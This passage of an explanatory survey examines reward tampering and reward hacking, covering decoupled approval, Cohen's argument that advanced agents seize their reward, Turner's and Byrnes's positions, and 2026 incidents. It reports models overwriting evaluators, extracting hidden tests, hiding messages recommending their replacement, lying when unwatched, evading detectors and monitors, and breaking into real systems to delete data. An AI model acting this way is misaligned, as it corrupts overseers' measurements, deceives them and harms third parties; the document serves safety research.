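Everitt and colleagues describe two remedies. The reward function could depend on everything the agent has done and seen, and give no reward to an agent that has visited the square with the pictures. Such a function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, but writing one that rewards only that policy would usually be harder than programming the policy. The function could instead base reward on the agent's own estimate of the state of the world. An agent that predicts its surroundings well needs to keep track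 of where the real diamonds are, so fake ones needn't raise its estimate. This works only if the designers can read those estimates accurately and the agent has no incentive to corrupt them.

### Approval for an action the agent did not take

Uesato and colleagues assume that the agent can tamper with any feedback it receives. As in MONA, training optimises only one step ahead, using a supervisor's approval of single actions. An agent trained this way can still gain from an action that immediately corrupts its own score. To prevent this, decoupled approval draws two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one and receives feedback on the other, called the query. Training adjusts only the probability of the query.

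Suppose the supervisor scores honest work 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives at that moment. The table shows the average scores of an agent that tampers half the time.

| Action scored | Feedback on the action taken | Feedback on an independent query |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 |
| Tampering | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

With decoupling, tampering raises both scores equally, so honest work still scores 1 higher and training makes honest work more common. Uesato and colleagues prove the general result for corruption that adds the same amount to the score of every query.

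Uesato and colleagues concede that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails if tampering raises only the scores of queries about tampering. In the example, honest work would then average 1 and tampering 5. But if the agent tampered only 5% of the time, tampering would average 0.5, less than honest work, so training would still discourage it. They suspect that decoupling often works for this reason, as long as tampering is rare to begin with.

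They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The world stores each feedback score as the distance between two blocks, which an agent can push or throw. The table gives the results for five of the agents.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
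| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with unalterable rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Short-sighted approval removed most of the tampering, and decoupling removed the rest. Without decoupling, agents tampered when they came across the blocks but didn't go looking for them. In a version based on Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

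The penalty failed because the agent learned to evade the detector by spinning between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without triggering the detector.

The approval in this experiment came from a network that Uesato and colleagues had trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge an action's long-term effects without seeing them, because the agent may never take the action.

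### Language models and their graders

Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, beginning with flattery, and then tested them in a new setting where they could alter a file that determined their reward. In rare cases the models tampered with the file, although training had never rewarded them for doing so. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, cite the experiment as evidence that reinforcing some hacks can lead a model to worse ones. The experiment shows that this can happen, but because the setting was artificial, it provides little evidence of how often it happens in practice.

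Agents quickly learn to tamper with their reward when tampering is easy. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested two small models that completed tasks and then graded their own work. When a model's grade was also its reward, the grades for one-sentence summaries rose close to the maximum, while the measured quality stayed around 0.05 out of 1. A model with an external reward reached about 0.20. When the grades didn't affect the reward, the models still overrated their summaries, but by much less. Africa and Ting warn that separating grades from reward may not be enough to prevent inflated grades if a model knows they influence people's decisions, such as whether to deploy it.

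*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a test closer to the gridworld, in which a model in training can edit the program that checks its code. The model replaces the checks with print statements that always pass.

Commercial models have done similar things without being set up to. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes examples from its tests in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one programming task, OpenAI's o3 replaced the evaluator with a function that always reported success. In another, it redefined the equality check so that every comparison returned true. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, but it was more than 43 times as common on another, perhaps because the model could see the whole scoring function there. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. When METR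 asked o3 ten times whether one reward-hacking plan followed the user's intentions, it answered "no" every time.

METR did not reward o3 for its scores. METR takes o3's cheating as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded, and then also cheated on similar tasks.

Later models have continued to do this. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Its examples involve extracting hidden tests and answers, which is reward hacking but leaves the scoring function intact. The cheating made the model's abilities hard to measure. Counting cheating as failure, METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human about 11 hours. Counting it as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours.

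Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models on more than programming. In two of their eight settings, an agent can avoid unfavourable feedback. A customer service agent can send its rating link to friendly customers and withhold it from angry ones, and an email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing it. Every leading model they tested exploited its instructions or scoring in most of the eight settings. In four pairs of open models, the version trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning did so 32% to 170% more often than its predecessor.

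A model can cheat out of habit, without considering what earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader would change its behaviour. Copies of o3, taken from a training run without safety training, were trained on invented documents. Some learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and others learned the reverse. In a task that forced a choice between the two, copies from late in the run broke a promise 87% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if they had learned that it rewarded honesty. For copies from earlier in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%. The later copies' choices therefore depended much more on what they believed would earn reward.

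Developers can penalise the hacks they detect, but this approach has the same weakness as the penalty in the apple-collecting world. In the experiments in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), penalties prevented the hacks a monitor caught, but the model still learned the hacks the monitor missed. The paper proposes using the monitor to control how the model learns from an example, while leaving the reward unchanged, so that the model has no incentive to evade the monitor.

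The newest results are better on a related problem, whether models stay within their permissions. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they were allowed to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test did not measure whether models altered their rewards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

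## Advanced agents that reason about where reward comes from

o3 had easy access to the scoring code when it overwrote its evaluator, but a more capable agent might look for the source of its reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would ask how its reward reaches it, test whether controlling that process is enough to earn reward, and then take control of it. Here "sufficiently advanced" means able to take over the world if it tried, so the argument doesn't cover current systems or even AI that only matches human ability.

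### The box and the camera

In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the idea with a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Nobody can write down the rules of the real world the way programmers can write down the rules of chess, so the agent has to learn what its reward depends on.

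Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Reward may depend on the number on the box, or on the number the camera records. The camera has always pointed at the box, so past rewards can't show which hypothesis is right. The agent could find out by holding a sheet of paper marked "1" in front of the camera.

Some invented numbers show when this test is worthwhile. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, and the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of w. The test takes one step. If reward follows the box, the agent loses 0.6, because it did no useful work in that step. If reward follows the camera, the agent earns 1 instead of 0.6, and can leave the paper in place for all the remaining steps. Over N steps, the test pays when

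w × 0.4N > (1 − w) × 0.6

| Steps the agent plans for | The test pays if w is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 100 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.15% |

An agent that plans far enough ahead will therefore test a hypothesis it considers very unlikely. If the test works, the agent earns the maximum for as long as nobody moves the paper. It can then do better only by making an interruption less likely, so it has a reason to secure the camera, the power supply and anything else people could use to stop it. Cohen and his co-authors conclude that the contest for these resources would end in everyone's death.

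### Six assumptions

Cohen restates and defends the argument's assumptions in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Each assumption supports a particular step, and the argument does not apply to a design that violates even one of them.

| Assumption | Step it supports | What would deny it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person | It considers that reward might follow the camera | An agent that is too weak, or that never thinks about reward |
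| 2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | It runs the test when the expected gain exceeds the cost | A pessimistic agent, or one that training keeps close to imitating people |
| 3. It has no large bias against the camera hypothesis | The hypothesis stays probable enough to test | An agent that knows only a toy world, such as chess |
| 4. The test is possible and cheap | The gain exceeds the cost | A myopic agent, or one that has stopped learning |
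| 5. If no theoretical argument could rule something out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it | The agent has some way to take control of its reward | Physical confinement of the agent and its operator |
| 6. An advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent at any game it is possible to win | People fail to stop it | Never building an agent this capable |

Cohen supports the first assumption with the example of an AI therapist, which could hardly outperform human therapists unless it was at least as good at guessing what lies behind a patient's depression. The third assumption depends more on the agent's history. For an agent that has only ever seen chess boards, "winning earns reward" is a much simpler theory than one about a computer that simulates chess and stores the result in a memory cell. Such an agent might never take the second theory seriously. But Cohen expects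 most economically useful agents to need a model of the real world, and developers will probably supply one they have already trained.

Cohen thinks the second assumption is the most likely to fail by accident. A pessimistic agent plans for the worst outcome it finds plausible, so it avoids experiments with uncertain results. Developers already keep many systems close to human behaviour during training, for unrelated reasons. Cohen expects them to do so less as agents surpass people, because imitation will then hold the agents back.

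The fifth assumption has the least support. Failing to find a reason why something is impossible is weak evidence that it is possible. Cohen replies that anyone who says an extremely capable agent could find no way to control its reward is making a claim about a vast number of possible plans, and should justify it. This reply is reasonable for an agent with internet access, but less convincing for one in a sealed room with its operator. Cohen accepts that such a design, with tripwires that end the episode if anything threatens the seal, could make the assumption false.

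In the essay, Cohen also estimates that humanity has at most a 61% chance of survival if human-level AI arrives by 2070. The total combines a 20% chance that governments successfully ban dangerous agents, 28% that a smaller group stops them by surveillance or force, 3% that nobody is careless, and 10% that every dangerously capable agent happens to violate at least one assumption. Cohen chose generous figures and added them as if the outcomes never overlapped. The figures are one person's guesses, and the list of assumptions is more useful than the total because anyone can check a particular design against it.

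Requiring human approval for every action and installing an off switch are familiar safeguards, but neither violates any of the six assumptions. If a person must approve every action, the agent needs a plan whose actions all look harmless. Cohen thinks it would need such a plan anyway, because gaining great power requires going unnoticed for a while. If the agent has an off switch, it can set up a second program to protect its reward that keeps running after someone turns off the original. In both cases Cohen assumes the agent is skilled enough to fool its overseers, so these safeguards may still stop a weaker agent.

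### A reason to appear cooperative

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that is watched closely during training and gets no chance to tamper. If it understands how reinforcement learning works, it can infer without running a test that each past success had the same immediate cause, a high number in some part of a computer's memory. They compare the agent to a bear cub that learns tricks for fish and, once it is a grown grizzly, can take the fish out of the trainer's hand.

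The agent would have a reason to deceive people long before it tampered with anything. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that honest work earns 0.6 per step for 1,000 steps, successful tampering earns 1 per step, and a failed attempt gets the agent permanently shut down. The agent's chance of success is 20% now and will be 90% in 200 steps, when it has more access.

| Plan | Expected return |
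|---|---|
| Work honestly throughout | 600 |
| Tamper now | 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 |
| Work honestly for 200 steps, then tamper | 0.6 × 200 + 0.9 × 800 = 840 |

The agent's best plan begins with 200 steps of good work, which an overseer could not distinguish from an honest agent's work. If the overseer asks the agent whether it would ever tamper, a truthful answer might lead to retraining and make it lose 240 units of reward. It therefore has an incentive to lie from the first step. The incentive disappears if tampering's chance of success never rises above 60%, because tampering would then yield no more reward per step than honest work.

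Bengio and colleagues call tampering the "uniquely *correct*" way for an agent to generalise from its training, which is too strong as a general claim. The agent's past rewards fit "do what people ask" just as well as "get a high number into memory". Elsewhere they add the condition that the agent "takes reward maximization seriously", and they also class tampering as a form of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a different goal from the one its designers intended. Their conclusion follows for agents that meet the condition, but whether training produces such agents remains an open question.

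### The objection that reward only reinforces

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training an agent with reward usually doesn't make it a reward optimiser. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. A training algorithm uses reward to determine which behaviour to strengthen, and the agent can go through this process without representing reward or wanting it.

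Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was doing beforehand, such as recognising rubbish, grasping it and carrying it to the bin. If the robot later discovered what the button does and pressed it itself, it would strengthen its tendency to press buttons and eventually stop tidying up. A robot that cares about a tidy room therefore has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks people avoid addictive drugs for similar reasons.

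One counterargument is that training selects agents that collect a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but did not produce people whose main aim is to do so. Training also selects for seeking whatever accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects does as well in training as one that seeks the goal or the reward.

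Another argument relies on theorems guaranteeing that some learning algorithms eventually learn the most rewarding policy. Turner points out that the guarantee depends on the agent exploring thoroughly. A real-world agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so the theorems don't show that it would discover the rewards of tampering.

Turner acknowledges limits to this objection. It applies to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without giving it a learned model of the world to plan with. Turner also expects capable agents to care about reward to some extent, though not primarily, and had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a trained language model. This last gap has become important because, unlike the robot, which knew nothing about reward when its habits formed, a language model has read about reward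 and reward hacking before its reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen.

Of the four premises, Turner disputes the one that the agent's choices track expected return. Tampering would still raise the return, so the incentive remains even if the agent doesn't act on it. Deception also remains possible. Quintin Pope remarks in Turner's essay that the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. Such a robot might mislead its trainers to protect its goal of tidying up, even if it had no interest in reward.

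### Replies to the objection

Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without pursuing reward deliberately. For example, an agent might have to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. At first it doesn't know what earns points in a game, so it has to form theories, test them and act on the best one. An agent that does well in many new settings must therefore be able to pursue reward deliberately, and Cohen expects it to discover that this strategy works elsewhere too. Cohen also rejects the comparison with people, because humans have innate desires, such as sexual attraction, that no reward taught them.

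The example shows that a versatile agent needs this ability, but not that reward becomes its overall aim. A person can work out how a game awards points, play hard for them, and lose interest when the game is over. Cohen further infers that an agent that uses a strategy in new games would come to use it everywhere. This is plausible if training keeps rewarding the strategy, but the example doesn't prove it.

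*"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025) calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an agent visibly does or on the state of the world. Almost all reward functions in use are behaviorist. They give the same reward to an agent that dislikes lying and one that dislikes being caught, because both avoid the lies that the function would detect.

In an invented training example, an honest answer earns a reward of 1, an undetected lie earns 3 and a detected lie earns −5. The grader catches 95% of lies in half of situations and 5% in the other half.

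| Policy | Closely watched | Barely watched | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never lie | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always lie | −4.6 | 2.6 | −1 |
| Lie only when barely watched | 1 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The penalties make constant lying a poor way to earn reward, but the most rewarding policy is to learn what the grader doesn't check. Byrnes thinks honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave, would have the same effect. An agent that falls for one would learn to recognise honeypots but would still have a motive to misbehave, just as a prisoner caught escaping several times still wants to be free and will walk out if a riot leaves the gate open.

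The table suggests that lying stops increasing the agent's expected reward once the grader catches more than 25% of lies in every kind of situation that the agent can tell apart. This is a weaker requirement than catching every violation, which Byrnes argues is necessary but impossible. It is still demanding, since a more capable agent can tell more situations apart.

Byrnes's argument doesn't require the agent to want reward, so it avoids much of Turner's objection. An agent that sincerely wants to write a great scientific paper would also benefit from a secret copy of itself on the internet that could buy computing power or hire ghostwriters. Byrnes expects agents to care about impressing their graders, but the argument doesn't rely on this. The argument is also mainly about model-based systems, which learn how the world works and choose the plan with the best predicted outcome. Such a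 system can think of a useful deception and carry it out on the first attempt, even if training never rewarded it.

Byrnes concedes that a given training run may miss a strategy that would earn more reward. He also concedes that the argument doesn't fit RLHF as developers use it today, because language models get most of their abilities from training on text, while RLHF makes only limited adjustments and mostly rewards one reply at a time. Byrnes is more worried about reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as coding. This kind of training has already produced models that lie and cheat, and if developers expand it greatly, it could overwhelm the good behaviour that models learned from text.

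### What each side predicts

| Situation | Cohen, Bengio and colleagues | Turner | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent can get the reward without doing the task | It takes the reward | It usually does the task | The argument works either way |
| It can break a rule without detection | It does so if this leads to more reward | It depends on which habits training strengthened | It does so if this helps with its goal |
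| Agents become more capable and plan further ahead | Tampering and concealment become more likely | Agents get better at protecting the values they have | Scheming becomes more likely if their ability comes mainly from reinforcement learning |

Byrnes uses "scheming" to mean pretending to cooperate while looking for chances to do serious harm. A schemer would also behave well in tests, so good behaviour there is weak evidence in this dispute. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes another agent that would try to look good in tests, one that wants developers to select it for deployment even if it has to give up reward.

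Experiments that separate the motives are more informative. Højmark and colleagues changed what copies of o3 believed about their grader. The later copies' choices depended heavily on those beliefs, which counts against Turner's view that reward matters little to trained models. But the copies had to choose between finishing a task and being honest, so the experiment didn't test whether they would choose reward itself over a task. The experiment by Denison and colleagues fits Turner's view better. Their models had learned to cheat and could rewrite their reward, but they rewrote it in far less than 1% of trials.

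Evidence also suggests that training a model to cheat can make it more willing to do serious harm. In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic describes a simulated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, based on a real incident involving OpenAI's models. The task had no honest solution, and the instructions said that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count. Anthropic made the attack technically easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. It had deliberately trained one version of Claude Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged reward hacking, and that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. Neither the ordinary Opus 4.8 nor any of the seven other production models ever did.

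The comparison with the ordinary Opus 4.8 suggests that the extra training caused the attacks, but it doesn't show that the altered model wanted reward. The instructions had ruled out credit for this kind of solution, so a habit of getting past obstacles explains the result at least as well.

### Models that entered real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in test records that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where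 Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

Anthropic's four cases had the same cause. Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret text. Each was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours per run.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
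|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used a leaked password or key to enter a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Decided it was on a copy of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
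| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

In July, Anthropic said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. By September it had decided that this explanation relied too much on the models' stated reasons. Its researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When other copies of Mythos 5 were shown the same computer outputs without the earlier steps, they were much more likely to judge them real. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

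Anthropic faulted the models for biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and for recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. It found no attempt to conceal anything, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. METR has agreed to investigate the cases independently.

This is much stronger evidence for the premise that a capable agent can find a harmful route than for the premise that the agent's choices track reward. The models found long and unexpected routes into systems nobody had meant them to reach, which also lends some support to Cohen's fifth assumption. But they were looking for the secret text, and none tried to alter how the exercise was scored. An agent pursuing the text itself and an agent pursuing the reward for finding it would have behaved the same way, as in the example of the agent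 whose camera has always pointed at the box.

Bengio and colleagues predict that an agent will hide its plans. The lack of concealment is only weak evidence against this, because a model that treats its surroundings as simulated sees little reason to hide anything, and because their argument concerns agents that can plan a takeover. Mythos 5 did show one faint sign of the behaviour they describe. In follow-up questioning, it was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

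Anthropic also searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found mixed evidence for Byrnes's theory. Mild forms appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes. The most common form in Mythos 5's training was an argument that the tests wouldn't check for some violation, which made up 42% of the flagged cases. Byrnes expects training to reward this kind of reasoning. But it did not become more common as training went on, as it should have if training had rewarded it strongly.

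Newer models did better when Anthropic recreated such situations. In an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake, which it was, so it is hard to say how they would behave on the real internet. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking in training explains much of the difference between models, and found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning.

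A model can mislead its overseers without trying to hide anything. Anthropic tested whether one of its language-model monitors would have detected the Mythos 5 incident. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, it flagged about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When the researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.
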